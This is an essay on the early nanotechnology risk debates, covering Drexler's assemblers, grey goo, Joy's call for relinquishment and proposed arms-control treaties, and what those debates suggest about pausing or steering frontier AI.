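# What the Early Nanotechnology Risk Debates Teach about Pausing or Steering AI

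## Nanotechnology and what people feared from it

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, the width of a few atoms side by side. Between 1986 and about 2010, engineers, campaigners and governments argued over whether one proposed branch of the field, molecular manufacturing, was too dangerous to develop. Its machines would build products by placing molecules one by one under programmed control. Some people wanted to give it up. Others wanted to write rules for it or have defences ready before anyone built it.

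The argument has returned with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time and the work of making more capable ones. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and some of the developers have warned that such systems could cause a catastrophe. They have proposed to ban, pause, slow or supervise the work, often for reasons similar to those given in the nanotechnology debate.

### One word, two technologies

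K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, made the word "nanotechnology" popular with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He meant by it, as he recalled in Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, the physicist Richard Feynman's vision of tiny machines that make atomically precise products. (The word itself is older. The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had used it for machining to nanometre accuracy, as Ventura (2026), in *Engines of Creation at 40*, points out.)

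By the early 2000s, most people who worked in "nanotechnology" instead made nanomaterials, which are substances made or used at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, such as carbon nanotubes or the very fine titanium dioxide in some sunscreens. These were already on sale. A nanotube has no moving parts, contains no instructions and cannot copy itself. In comments under a journal article, Drexler (2008), in *No gooey nonsense*, called any connection between nanoparticles and his own subject "absurd".

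Molecular manufacturing is also called molecular nanotechnology or atomically precise manufacturing. Umbrello and Baum (2018) wrote in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* that it does not exist and may not be feasible, but that its effects could be dramatic if it is. Living cells are a partial proof of principle, since their ribosomes build proteins molecule by molecule from instructions in RNA. Chemists long argued over whether engineers could get from there to a programmable factory for hard materials.

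The shared name caused practical problems. A sunscreen maker could end up answering questions about swarms of robots, and a newspaper reader could mistake a toxicologist's finding about inhaled particles for evidence about machines that nobody had built.

### Assemblers and replicators

Drexler used the term "assembler" for a molecular machine that could build other structures, including copies of itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints his description at length. The machine looks like a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring in molecules for fuel and building material. Behind the box, a reader runs along a tape, a polymer whose bumps code instructions much as holes do in punched paper. The reader translates the instructions into movements of the arm and changes of the tool at its tip. The arm moves each group of atoms to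 the unfinished workpiece, where a chemical reaction bonds the group on contact.

Drexler imagined this machine with about a million atoms and as many as ten thousand moving parts. He reasoned that an arm fifty million times shorter than a human one should be able to swing about fifty million times faster. He then assumed a much lower speed of a million operations a second, about as fast as a fast enzyme works.

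A replicator is any device that makes copies of itself. An assembler cannot do this alone, because it needs materials, energy, instructions and the machinery to use them. Drexler's replicator therefore adds an instruction tape and its reader, chemical processors, several more arms and a simple computer.

The popular picture went further, to a "universal assembler" able to make anything. Drexler used that phrase in a section heading, but he also wrote in the same book that assemblers could not build everything that could exist. He was still correcting the point decades later, in *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. (One of his two interviewers was Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic.) By then Drexler had in mind a "nanofactory", a desktop-sized or larger plant in which fixed arrays of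 nanoscale devices make parts and pass them on for assembly. Such a plant could make the pieces of another plant, but it could not move around or survive in the wild.

### The doubling example

Drexler frightened people with a calculation of how quickly his replicator could copy itself. He estimated that it would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, then rounded up to a billion to leave a wide margin for error. At a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, a little under 17 minutes, which is about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions.

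If one such replicator is left in a bottle of chemicals for ten hours, or 36,000 seconds, it has time to copy itself 36 times. Its copies also copy themselves, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. After *t* seconds there are 2 to the power *t*/1,000 replicators, and after ten hours there are 2³⁶, or 68,719,476,736.

Sixty-eight billion of these machines would still be hard to see, weighing between one and two milligrams in total if their atoms weigh about as much as carbon atoms. On the same assumption, the population would weigh a tonne after about 18 hours, in line with Drexler's remark that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day. The formula predicts that they would outweigh the Earth before the end of the second day, but by then it clearly no longer describes anything physical.

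The bottle example leaves out several limits on growth. The bottle holds a fixed stock of raw material, and growth stops when it runs out. Outside a bottle, a replicator would have to extract its atoms from compounds in soil, wood or air. It needs energy for every operation. It also gives off heat, and a dense mass of machines doubling every quarter of an hour would overheat unless it could shed that heat. Machines in the middle of the mass would also be cut off from supplies. Drexler never denied the need for materials and energy. In 2015 he gave Open Philanthropy the same figure of 1,000 seconds for a metre-scale nanofactory to make the parts of another, but "given adequate energy inputs and cooling". Once people began to design defences, they studied separately how tightly heat and energy would limit a real outbreak.

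Even with these corrections, there would still be little warning for as long as growth stayed exponential. A population at a thousandth of some dangerous size is only ten doublings away from it, which at Drexler's speed would take less than three hours.

### Accident, weapons and toxic particles

Grey goo is the scenario in which runaway replicators consume the living world. In 2000, Robert Freitas, a researcher on molecular manufacturing, proposed a more exact name, "global ecophagy", in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*. The idea comes from *Engines of Creation*, where Drexler imagined artificial "plants" that crowd out real ones with inedible foliage, and tough omnivorous "bacteria" that spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. He presented it mainly as an accident that would be catastrophic even if it happened only once.

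He later explained that he had described a worst case because he feared the public would be too taken with the benefits to look at the risks. He had not expected the scenario to dominate discussion. According to University of Toronto Magazine, Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* turned it into swarms of tiny, flying, evolving robots that attack people.

Technical opinion moved the other way. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that studied molecular manufacturing and its dangers, broke grey goo down into five abilities that one small device would have to combine:

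- moving through the environment;
- a shell against chemicals and ultraviolet light;
- a complete set of its own blueprints, with computers to interpret them;
- a metabolism that breaks random chemicals down into simple feedstock;
- fabrication, which turns the feedstock into more machines.

A nanofactory needs the last of these, and its fabricators would stop working once unplugged. The group concluded that molecular manufacturing posed "absolutely no risk" of grey goo by accident, but its argument supports that conclusion only for people who build the recommended kind of factory. Freitas and Merkle, who quote the passage with approval, concede that the safety of one design does not stop anyone from building another.

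Deliberate harm was a separate fear, and by 2004 Drexler thought it the more serious one. In a paper that year, he and Chris Phoenix, a co-founder of the same group, wrote that weapons would be easier to build than self-replicating machines and more likely to attract investment. They therefore treated the danger as a problem of military competition and arms control. Cheap, fast, general-purpose manufacturing could produce weapons as readily as medical supplies. Grey goo could also be made deliberately, for blackmail or by the sort of hobbyist who releases computer viruses. Umbrello and Baum's later assessment was more mixed. They counted violence by rogue actors among the harms of molecular manufacturing, but they also thought the technology might help nuclear disarmament, and they declined to quantify either effect.

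The third fear was that very small particles might be toxic. A gram of particles 10 nanometres across has a thousand times the surface area of a gram of particles 10 micrometres across. Chemical reactions happen at surfaces, so a substance that is harmless as a coarse powder may behave differently in the lungs at the smaller size. Long, thin carbon nanotubes also reminded toxicologists of asbestos. Unlike assemblers, these materials could be tested in a laboratory, and workers and customers were already exposed to them.

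Accidents call for design rules and containment, weapons for treaties and inspection, and toxic powders for testing and exposure limits. People in the debate who asked whether "nanotechnology" should stop were often asking about only one of these dangers.

### Four kinds of response

Relinquishment is the most drastic response. In a 2000 essay, the computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, used the word to mean deliberately giving up the development of a technology, and the pursuit of some of the knowledge behind it, because it is too dangerous. The inventor Ray Kurzweil instead proposed fine-grained relinquishment, which means giving up only specific dangerous designs, such as replicators able to live in the wild, while the wider field continues.

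A moratorium is a halt on a defined activity that lasts until stated conditions hold, and its effect depends largely on which activity it covers. In 2000, Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on self-replicating machines that forage for themselves. He exempted software simulations and purely biological work, which already had its own guidelines. Nobody could build such a machine, so his halt would have interrupted very little. A few years later, campaigners demanded a moratorium on new nanomaterials, which would have delayed actual products.

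The Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped to found, drew up voluntary guidelines for molecular manufacturing, which are rules that developers adopt without being legally required to. Such guidelines are one form of guided development, which lets a technology advance while shaping it through rules, testing, design choices and oversight.

Defensive development means building protective technology before, or faster than, the technology it protects against. Drexler's version was the active shield, an automated defence that would find and destroy dangerous replicators.

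Many people held several of these positions at once. Freitas and Merkle wanted a ban on the most dangerous systems, lighter regulation and monitoring for the rest, and defences in place beforehand. They rejected only the attempt to stop the whole field.

### The main dates

- **1986:** Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation*.
- **1992:** Drexler publishes *Nanosystems*, a more cautious technical case that such machines are possible in principle.
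- **2000:** Joy's essay appears in *Wired* magazine and Freitas publishes his paper on ecophagy. The Foresight Institute circulates its guidelines. The United States announces its National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme.
- **2001:** *Scientific American* prints both Drexler (2001), in *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology*, and an attack on the idea of assemblers by the chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley.
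- **2003:** The ETC Group, a campaigning organisation based in Canada, calls for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. Drexler and Smalley argue about assemblers in print.
- **2004:** Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering report on nanotechnology and reject a moratorium. Phoenix and Drexler set out their case for manufacturing without free-living replicators.
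- **2007:** The research organisation Battelle and the Foresight Nanotech Institute publish a technical roadmap towards atomically precise manufacturing.
- **2007 to 2010:** Alfred Nordmann, Arie Rip, Armin Grunwald and other scholars object that speculation about remote nanotechnology draws attention away from the kind already in use.

### Where molecular manufacturing stands now

Nobody has built an assembler. The closest work comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert et al., 2026) reports using single molecules as tools to place two-carbon units at chosen spots on silicon, at 4 degrees above absolute zero. Between 84 and 97% of attempts worked, depending on the step, and the longest carbon chain had four atoms. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin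 et al., 2026), from the same company, reports that a redesigned tool pulled a silicon atom out of the surface in all 163 attempts. Both experiments performed one operation at a time, whereas Drexler's replicator would have to place a billion atoms in under 17 minutes. The *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) still lists power, control and the rate of assembly among the problems to overcome.

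## Drexler's 1986 case against suppression, and the arms race objection

In chapters 11 and 12 of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler examined how people might stop or control replicating assemblers, and he applied nearly all of the argument to advanced AI as well. He concluded that suppression would fail, and that a partly successful campaign would do more harm than one that failed completely. He was writing during the Cold War and had the Soviet Union in mind as the rival.

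### Why it mattered who came first

Drexler argued that replicators could become abundant within days of the first one working. Engineers could also practise what he called "design-ahead". Because atoms are standard parts with known behaviour, a team could design weapons on a computer years before anyone had an assembler to build them. The first state to get an assembler could then turn its finished designs into a decisive military force very quickly.

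Drexler worried about what such a state would do at home as well as abroad. Nuclear weapons can destroy a city but can't be used to govern it, whereas a government with assemblers and advanced AI could fill a country with tiny surveillance devices or drug its population. It would also no longer need workers, and he thought the need for their labour had been one reason for governments to avoid mass killing.

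Defences would come late because a replicator that only feeds and copies itself is much simpler to design than a system that can hunt down every such replicator, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. Building the defences would also require assemblers. Even a careful developer would therefore go through a period when dangerous replicators were possible and protection did not yet exist.

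### The options he rejected

The simplest response is for individuals to refuse to do the research. Drexler quickly dismissed this, arguing that most people aren't researchers and so already refrain, and that somebody else will carry on the work.

Local suppression means lobbying for laws that stop the research in one city, country or alliance. This approach often works for pollution, because closing a local source makes the local air cleaner. But a replicator built abroad is just as dangerous to a country that has banned its own research. Campaigners can win only where the public has some power over its government, so at most they would take the democracies out of the race and leave the lead to a more repressive state.

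Drexler contrasted this with unilateral nuclear disarmament, for which he thought there was a reasonable case. Nuclear weapons cannot occupy a country, and a population can go on resisting an enemy who has them, but he thought nobody could resist an enemy with assemblers. He also objected on practical grounds that a campaign for a ban uses up activists' time and turns worried researchers, who might have been allies, into opponents.

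Drexler found a verifiable worldwide ban more promising, but saw two obstacles. The first was defining what to ban. A nuclear weapons programme needs particular isotopes of rare metals, so negotiators can specify what they are banning. But biochemistry leads to nanotechnology, and ordinary computing to AI, in small steps that each bring medical, military or economic benefits, with no obvious place to stop. The second obstacle was inspection. Reactors and missiles are big, which limits how large a force a country can hide, but replicators are microscopic and software is intangible, so no one could be sure that some laboratory, or eventually some hacker in a basement, was not close to a breakthrough. Drexler thought this made a worldwide ban "almost impossible" to negotiate and enforce.

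If agreement failed, one power could try to impose a ban by force. Since it could not rely on inspection, it would have to conquer and occupy hostile countries with nuclear weapons. It would then have to suppress research in its own laboratories and monitor the whole world forever. If it missed any research, the threat would emerge after the conqueror had prevented open work on defences.

Drexler was nearly as critical of strategies for going ahead. An all-out secret programme would involve too many people for too long to stay secret, and Soviet leaders who learned of it might attack while they still could. A balance of power had kept some sort of peace for forty years, but only because a country could fall several years behind without becoming helpless. He wrote that with fast replicators, a lag of a single day could be fatal.

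Drexler thought joint development with the Soviet bloc was more practical than it sounded. Engineers share a language of mathematics and diagrams, and the United States and the Soviet Union had flown a joint space mission in the 1970s. Serious arms inspection would also require letting each side's experts into the other's laboratories anyway. But he argued that joint development would give both sides weapons without giving either a defense. He compared them to two gunmen with weapons drawn, either of whom could remove the threat by shooting first.

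Drexler thought pressure from activists would be essential for postponing particular threats until defences were ready, but he disagreed with people who wanted to halt the whole advance.

### A lead, sealed laboratories and shields

Drexler called the organisation that would build the first assembler the "leading force". He expected one or more governments to control it, and he wanted them to be the cooperating democracies, which he thought were already ahead in software and biotechnology. They would need a lead large enough to proceed with caution, because people who think they are losing a race may panic. Their institutions would need checks and balances and as much openness as the work allowed, and they might offer the Soviet Union a role.

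The leading force would begin by making replicators that could not live in the wild. Engineers could add a counter that stops the copying after a fixed number of rounds, or make the machine depend on a synthetic "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. They could also store several copies of the machine's instructions in it, so that it could correct errors instead of mutating.

Drexler put great trust in this kind of redundancy. He imagined a bridge that needs five cables, each of which snaps at random about once a year and takes a day to replace. The bridge would last about ten years with six cables and more than ten million years with ten. A reader later found a problem in the arithmetic, but the lifetime does grow at least that steeply. The result depends on the cables failing independently. Ten cables with the same design fault might all snap in the same storm, so Drexler proposed heavy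 testing and a mixture of designs.

Theft was harder to prevent because thieves, unlike simple replicators, can think. Drexler hoped to make it less tempting by giving the world "limited assemblers". These would make houses, cars or computers, but nobody could reprogram them without special tools. People who already had cheap goods would have less reason to develop their own assembler.

Scientists would still want assemblers that they could program freely. For them he designed the sealed assembler laboratory, a device the size of a thumb that plugs into a computer. The user moves a simulated arm on a screen while a real arm inside the device moves real molecules. The working space is no wider than a human hair, and several layers surround it. From the outside in, they are:

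- sensors that detect any attempt to open the device;
- a thick shell of prestressed diamond composite;
- thermal insulation;
- a peppercorn-sized shell of metal and oxidiser, which burns almost as hot as the surface of the Sun if a sensor sets it off;
- a smaller shell, then more sensors.

This device lets information out but not matter. Someone who used it to invent a useful circuit or medical tool could submit the design to a public safety review, and limited assemblers would then make it outside. But the design of a dangerous replicator is also information, so it could get out too. It would be harmless as long as every assembler outside was limited, so the scheme is only as safe as the leading force's control over unrestricted assemblers.

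To protect that control, the leading force could destroy its records of how it made the first crude assemblers. Drexler saw all these measures as ways to gain time. He thought that only policing on a totalitarian scale could prevent independent development forever, and that under anything like a modern government, such policing would be about as dangerous as what it prevented.

The leading force would use the time to build active shields, made of nanomachines that would act somewhat like white blood cells. The shields would have to stop even replicators that an intelligent enemy had designed to evade them. Engineers, hobbyists and automated design programs would test threats against defences on a small scale in sealed laboratories. The most promising shields would then be tested in Earthlike environments in space.

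Drexler admitted that he could not yet describe a working shield. He believed that one was possible because living things have defended themselves against viruses and bacteria for a billion years, though with many failures. Defenders also fight on home ground, with prepared positions, stockpiles and allies. (Joy later objected that a shield might attack the biosphere itself, as an immune system attacks the body in autoimmune disease.)

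Drexler made two further assumptions that are easier to doubt. He supposed that automated engineering might run a million times faster than human engineers, and so make a million years' worth of progress in one year. He also supposed that shields would face only what someone could gather in secret, because the leading force would probably use its strength to stop any opponent from catching up. This fits badly with his next chapter, where he hoped that rivals would see no advantage in attacking a leader who threatened no government's control of its own territory. Under his proposals, the leading force would leave a rival such as the Soviet Union in control of its territory but would probably never let it catch up.

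### What the argument depends on

The case against suppression rests on three premises:

1. Many states, and eventually small groups, can build the technology, so nobody can stop it by abstaining.
2. Outsiders cannot reliably detect someone who breaks a ban.
3. Whoever succeeds first gains an advantage that the others can neither resist nor make up.

If all three are true, a ban restrains only the people who obey it, and anyone who breaks it wins everything. But any of the three could be false.

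If only a few countries could build assemblers, perhaps because the work needed a rare material or an enormous factory, those countries could negotiate among themselves. A halt by the leading country would delay the technology until another caught up. Even a local ban would matter if it covered one of the few places where the work could be done.

If cheating were easy to detect, a worldwide ban would become realistic. Negotiators would still have to decide what to prohibit, but they could limit the ban to activities inspectors could see, even if that left some worrying research legal.

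If coming first brought only a modest advantage, a country that obeyed a ban while another cheated would fall behind for a while, but the cheat could not dominate it. Unilateral restraint and a balance of power would both become tolerable. So would imperfect inspection, because inspectors only have to catch a cheat before its advantage becomes decisive. Inspectors who take six months to find a secret laboratory would be good enough if that took ten years, but useless if it took a day.

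The premises give less support to the other half of the strategy. Someone could accept all three and still doubt that the democracies would stay ahead, that they would use their lead well, or that shields would be ready before that lead ran out.

Twenty years after the book appeared, Drexler (2006) noted in *Engines of Creation 2.0* that the Soviet Union had fallen, and by then he preferred desktop factories to tiny self-replicating machines. The change in design made accidents less likely, but it did not make a ban much easier to police, because a desktop factory is still easy to hide.

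### Gubrud's objection to racing

Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, accepted much of this technical picture but thought that a race for the lead would end in war. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), he doubted that any country would get far enough ahead to be safe. Universities and companies in many countries were already doing the early research. The cost also rises steeply the earlier a country tries to develop the technology, so even a huge programme might gain only a few years, and countries that could not afford one would not be far behind.

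The leader would have those few years to decide whether to impose a world order that stopped any competitor from rising. It would face nuclear arsenals during that time, and Gubrud thought elected politicians would be reluctant to attack a large country that had not provoked them. The leader's rivals could not count on that reluctance, so he expected their fear of a decisive lead to start an arms race, even though he thought such a lead implausible.

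Gubrud argued that self-replicating factories would bring two kinds of instability, both concepts he borrowed from Cold War strategy. An arms race is unstable if a side can gain a significant advantage by surging ahead, and a crisis is unstable if a side can gain such an advantage by moving first, for instance by mobilising or attacking.

The arms race follows because doubling turns a short delay into a large disadvantage. If two rivals have factories that copy themselves every 15 minutes, the one that starts an hour late is four doublings behind and has one-sixteenth of the other's capacity for as long as both keep doubling. Gubrud thought that even an imbalance of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack. The side that started late begins to catch up only when the other runs short of materials or energy, perhaps within hours, and the war may have begun by then. A government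 that suspected a rival of starting could not safely wait to find out.

Crises would be most dangerous where the two sides' forces mingle, in the oceans and in orbit. As both sides add more and smaller weapons, the distance between enemies shrinks and strikes arrive sooner. An attacker who fires everywhere at once has an advantage, because a warning cannot travel faster than light. Swarms of small sensors would also make it impossible to hide missile submarines, whose concealment had helped keep the Cold War stable.

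Nuclear deterrence might weaken too. Gubrud described machines that could dig deep shelters for a whole population, perhaps within days, interceptors in almost any number, and insect-sized devices that could enter a rival's territory and disable its weapons. A country that feared this might build more warheads, and he could imagine arsenals of millions.

These figures are as speculative as Drexler's. Gubrud conceded that early systems would be slower and would need vats, special materials and more energy. With a doubling time of a month instead of 15 minutes, an hour's delay would hardly matter. He also argued that AI able to run factories and weapons without people would lead to much the same dangers even if assemblers never worked. Competition between the United States and China over AI has made this argument more familiar.

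He and Drexler disagreed less than it may seem. Drexler, too, had warned that a secret crash programme might provoke an attack and that a balance of power would not last. The main question was how long a lead would be and how rivals would react to it, which neither man could measure in advance. A long lead that rivals tolerated would give the democracies time to build shields, but if the lead were short, or rivals expected its holder to use it against them, trying to stay ahead could bring on the war that Drexler wanted to avoid.

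Gubrud wanted arms control, starting with a treaty against weapons in orbit and ground-based weapons aimed at objects in space. He granted that an outright ban on making weapons with assemblers was easy to dismiss as unverifiable. But he thought governments could check whether a country was mass-producing weapons, or preparing factories to do so, because a vast arsenal is harder to hide than a laboratory. Each country would have to let its treaty partners keep monitoring equipment on its territory.

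Gubrud's own estimate of how fast a build-up could happen makes this difficult. If it takes a day, monitors can give only a few hours' warning, so a treaty would have to restrict the plants and materials long before any build-up began. Gubrud also expected governments to abandon a weak treaty in a serious crisis, so he wanted controls in place during peacetime. Ultimately, he saw no way to avoid war except an integrated international security system, in effect a single global regime.

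### Howard's inner space treaty

In *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction* (2002), Sean Howard, the editor of the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, sketched two versions of a treaty on "inner space", by which he meant the atomic and molecular scale.

One version adapts the 1967 Outer Space Treaty almost clause by clause. States could use nanotechnology for peaceful purposes but could not develop, test or deploy nanotechnological weapons. Governments would authorise and supervise companies in their countries. All facilities and devices would be open to inspection by other member states that gave reasonable notice and offered the same access in return.

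The other version prohibits all nanotechnology, including civilian work. An Organisation for the Prohibition of Nanotechnology would run a worldwide monitoring system and could refer violators to the United Nations Security Council. Members would have to accept challenge inspections, which another member can demand when it suspects cheating. Howard left the technical details of the monitoring to an annex that he did not draft.

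The Outer Space Treaty was an awkward model because its inspection clause covers installations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies, while universities and companies worldwide were already doing nanotechnology. Howard acknowledged the difference in scale. He also asked, but did not answer, how inspectors would determine the purpose of research, who would distinguish defensive from offensive work, and how companies would protect trade secrets.

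A total ban on nanotechnology avoids some of those questions. The Foresight Institute, in a web notice also called *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, objected that such a ban, if enforceable, would essentially stop all scientific and technological advance. "All" is an exaggeration, but much of chemistry, biology and electronics does take place at the nanoscale.

Howard also saw a timing problem. Nobody could define the weapons well enough to control them while they were hypothetical, and it might be too late once they were real. He saw no realistic chance of early negotiations and asked only that governments start to discuss the subject. Gsponer (2002) repeated the call a few months later in *From the Lab to the Battlefield?*, an article about new kinds of nuclear weapon.

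### Altmann's limits on things inspectors can see

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the University of Dortmund, found the inner space treaty "not very convincing". In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, Altmann (2005) proposed limits on particular products instead. Preventive arms control means judging a military technology before armies have it. For each likely use, he asked whether it would undermine existing treaties or the laws of war, make war more likely, or endanger people in peacetime. He then looked for limits that inspectors could check, and recommended them in seven areas.

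| Area | Proposed limit | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered sensors | Ban on self-contained devices smaller than 3 to 5 cm | On-site inspection with magnifying equipment |
| Conventional weapons | Ban on metal-free small arms and ammunition, and on missiles smaller than 20 to 50 cm | On-site inspection |
| Changes to the body | Ten-year moratorium on implants and other changes without a direct medical purpose | Access to surgical records, staff and patients, if needed |
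| Armed vehicles without crews | Ban; failing that, a human decision before any weapon fires | Looking at vehicles from outside; no practical check on the fallback rule |
| Small robots | Ban below 20 to 50 cm, with a few exceptions | On-site inspection, with microscopes for the smallest |
| Space weapons | Complete ban | Radar and telescopes, plus inspection before launch |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Keep the existing conventions and clarify that they cover artificial microscopic systems | Existing chemical inspections; a new protocol for biological weapons |

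Altmann often used size as a criterion because an inspector can see whether a robot is shorter than 20 centimetres. A robot's autonomy is harder to check because it depends on software, which the owner can easily change and would not want to show to a foreign official. But a size limit also catches harmless machines. Altmann applied the 20-centimetre limit to civilians as well as armies, and even wanted restrictions on toy robots, though he made exceptions for surgery, narrow pipes, dangerous buildings and the exploration of other planets.

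He accepted that nobody could verify compliance with the rule requiring a human decision before a weapon fires. This did not trouble him much, because inspectors cannot verify compliance with most of the laws of war in advance either, and people still use those laws to judge conduct afterwards.

The United States was spending between four and ten times as much on military nanotechnology research as the rest of the world combined, so Altmann also thought it could give up the most dangerous applications for a considerable time without being threatened by another country's. He thought other countries could use that time to agree on binding limits with it. Drexler, by contrast, had wanted the leading country to use its lead to build shields. Spending is only a rough measure of a country's lead, but the gap made Altmann's proposal plausible for products such as micro-robots.

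Altmann's seven limits were not designed for molecular manufacturing. He took that possibility seriously but left it out of the 2005 report for lack of space, and a limit set in centimetres would not help anyone find a hidden assembler. He did conclude that small and pervasive technologies would eventually require very intrusive inspection and international criminal law, which is close to Gubrud's view. In a lecture summary from the same period, he wrote that molecular nanotechnology would bring much greater dangers than other military uses, mainly through a race in autonomous weapons production and pressure to attack first.

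States did not adopt either of Howard's drafts or Altmann's package of limits. The older conventions on chemical and biological weapons cover some of what the two men feared. But the British disarmament group Article 36 (2017) still warned that existing treaties might not cover some weapons made with nanomaterials, and that metal-free guns and miniature weapons might escape verification. Drexler's claim that inspectors would miss molecular manufacturing remains untested, because there has never been any for them to find.

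## Bill Joy's call for relinquishment and the replies to it

Drexler argued in 1986 that a ban would fail because assemblers would eventually be within almost anyone's reach. In April 2000 Bill Joy made much the same prediction but argued that if almost anyone could use these technologies to kill on a vast scale, people should not develop the most dangerous of them.

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, traced his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he heard Ray Kurzweil argue in a hotel bar that intelligent robots were coming soon. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book. One passage describes people who hand more and more decisions to machines, because the machines decide better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. In a second scenario, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs everyone else. Joy discovered that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore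 Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. He thought Kaczynski was criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning and felt he had to confront it.

Joy had enjoyed *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, but physicists later convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. Then, in the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made of single molecules were now practical. Joy inferred that computers could keep improving until about 2030, when they would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 and could support human-level intelligence. He also thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years.

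### Joy's argument

Joy grouped genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together, and by robotics he mainly meant intelligent machines. He argued that all three could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ or a replicator can spread worldwide from one small release.

Joy's next premise was that individuals and small groups could do this, because the new technologies would require neither rare materials nor large facilities. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large programmes. Joy thought that with the new technologies knowledge alone would be enough, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

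He also thought the pressure to go ahead would be stronger than in the past, because companies were developing these technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century largely in their own laboratories. Each step would be small and sensible by itself. The last one might come suddenly, without the huge final effort the first atomic bomb had needed.

Joy worried about accidents as well as terrorists. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, published the same year, he said he was less concerned about a megalomaniac from a James Bond film than about a normal business venture with an unforeseen, disastrous result.

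Joy's premises are about using a technology, though they are easily misread as being about inventing it. A small group might be able to grow an engineered germ from published instructions without being able to work out those instructions. In that case, the world's large laboratories can prevent the danger by not doing the research. If a small group could also work out the instructions, the laboratories' restraint would achieve much less. Joy never clearly separated the two cases, although most of the replies to him depend on the difference.

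### Why he rejected shields

Joy considered alternatives before settling on relinquishment. Some people had proposed that humanity spread into space as soon as possible. He asked who would take responsibility for the people left behind, and he suspected that the same dangers would follow the colonists.

He spent longer on defences. He worried that Drexler's active shield might attack the biosphere, and he compared it with the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke, who knew about the discussions of that plan, thought a complete defence might be possible in a century or so, but expected the work to produce weapons so terrible that nobody would bother with missiles. Joy thought the same would happen with shields against replicators, germs or robots. He also doubted that anyone could build the shields in time.

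In his interview with Walker, he added that a defender has to be perfect. An attacker needs only one virus that works, while the defender has to stop every virus, including ones nobody has seen before.

Some of these objections are stronger than others. Joy asserted that nothing could prevent a shield from attacking the biosphere, but did not explain why designers could not limit its targets. The timing objection is harder to answer, because Drexler himself expected a dangerous period before the shields were ready. A defence has to be perfect only if a single breach is fatal. If an outbreak spread slowly enough for people to notice and contain it, a partial defence could save most of them, which is why Freitas tried that same spring to calculate how fast an outbreak could grow.

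### What he wanted people to give up

Joy defined relinquishment as a decision "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He did not say which technologies or which knowledge, so his essay contains no list that a government could have turned into law.

Several passages suggest that Joy had a fairly narrow relinquishment in mind. He thought golden rice, a source of vitamin A, was probably good if its developers took proper care. His main fear about genetic engineering was that it would let someone create a plague. When he discussed enforcement, he wrote of giving up "certain" technologies and said that inspectors would have to tell forbidden activities from legitimate ones. Closing down whole fields would have left few legitimate activities in them.

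Other passages suggest that Joy wanted something broader. He called for limits on knowledge as well as products, and knowledge is hard to divide up. He also questioned the pursuit of near-immortality and of endless economic growth. In May 2000, he announced at the National Science Foundation's headquarters, "I won't work on nanotechnology", as Jackson (2000) reported in *Sun's Bill Joy doubts good things will come in small packages*. He was speaking only for himself, and at the same event he suggested limiting only "some" research, but a listener could easily have concluded that he wanted the whole field to stop.

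### Biological weapons, inspection and an oath

Joy's "shining example" of relinquishment was the American decision to give up biological weapons. President Nixon ended the programme in 1969 without waiting for any other country to do the same. As Joy explained it, these weapons take an enormous effort to create, but rogue states or terrorists can then easily copy them, so the United States would have been creating a threat to itself by developing them. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993.

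This is a good precedent for one part of his argument. When a weapon is hard to invent but easy to copy, the country best able to invent it gains security by choosing not to, even if no other country promises anything.

The biological weapons ban is a worse precedent for enforcement. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Joy wrote that enforcing relinquishment would require a verification system like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale. The convention had no such system. Negotiators were still trying to design one when his essay appeared, and their talks collapsed the following year. Despite the Soviet cheating, the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that had given up assemblers might have had no such protection if Drexler was right about how decisive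 they would be.

The United States also gave up only the weapons, while biologists continued to study the same germs for medicine. The precedent therefore fits a narrow ban better than a halt to a whole field.

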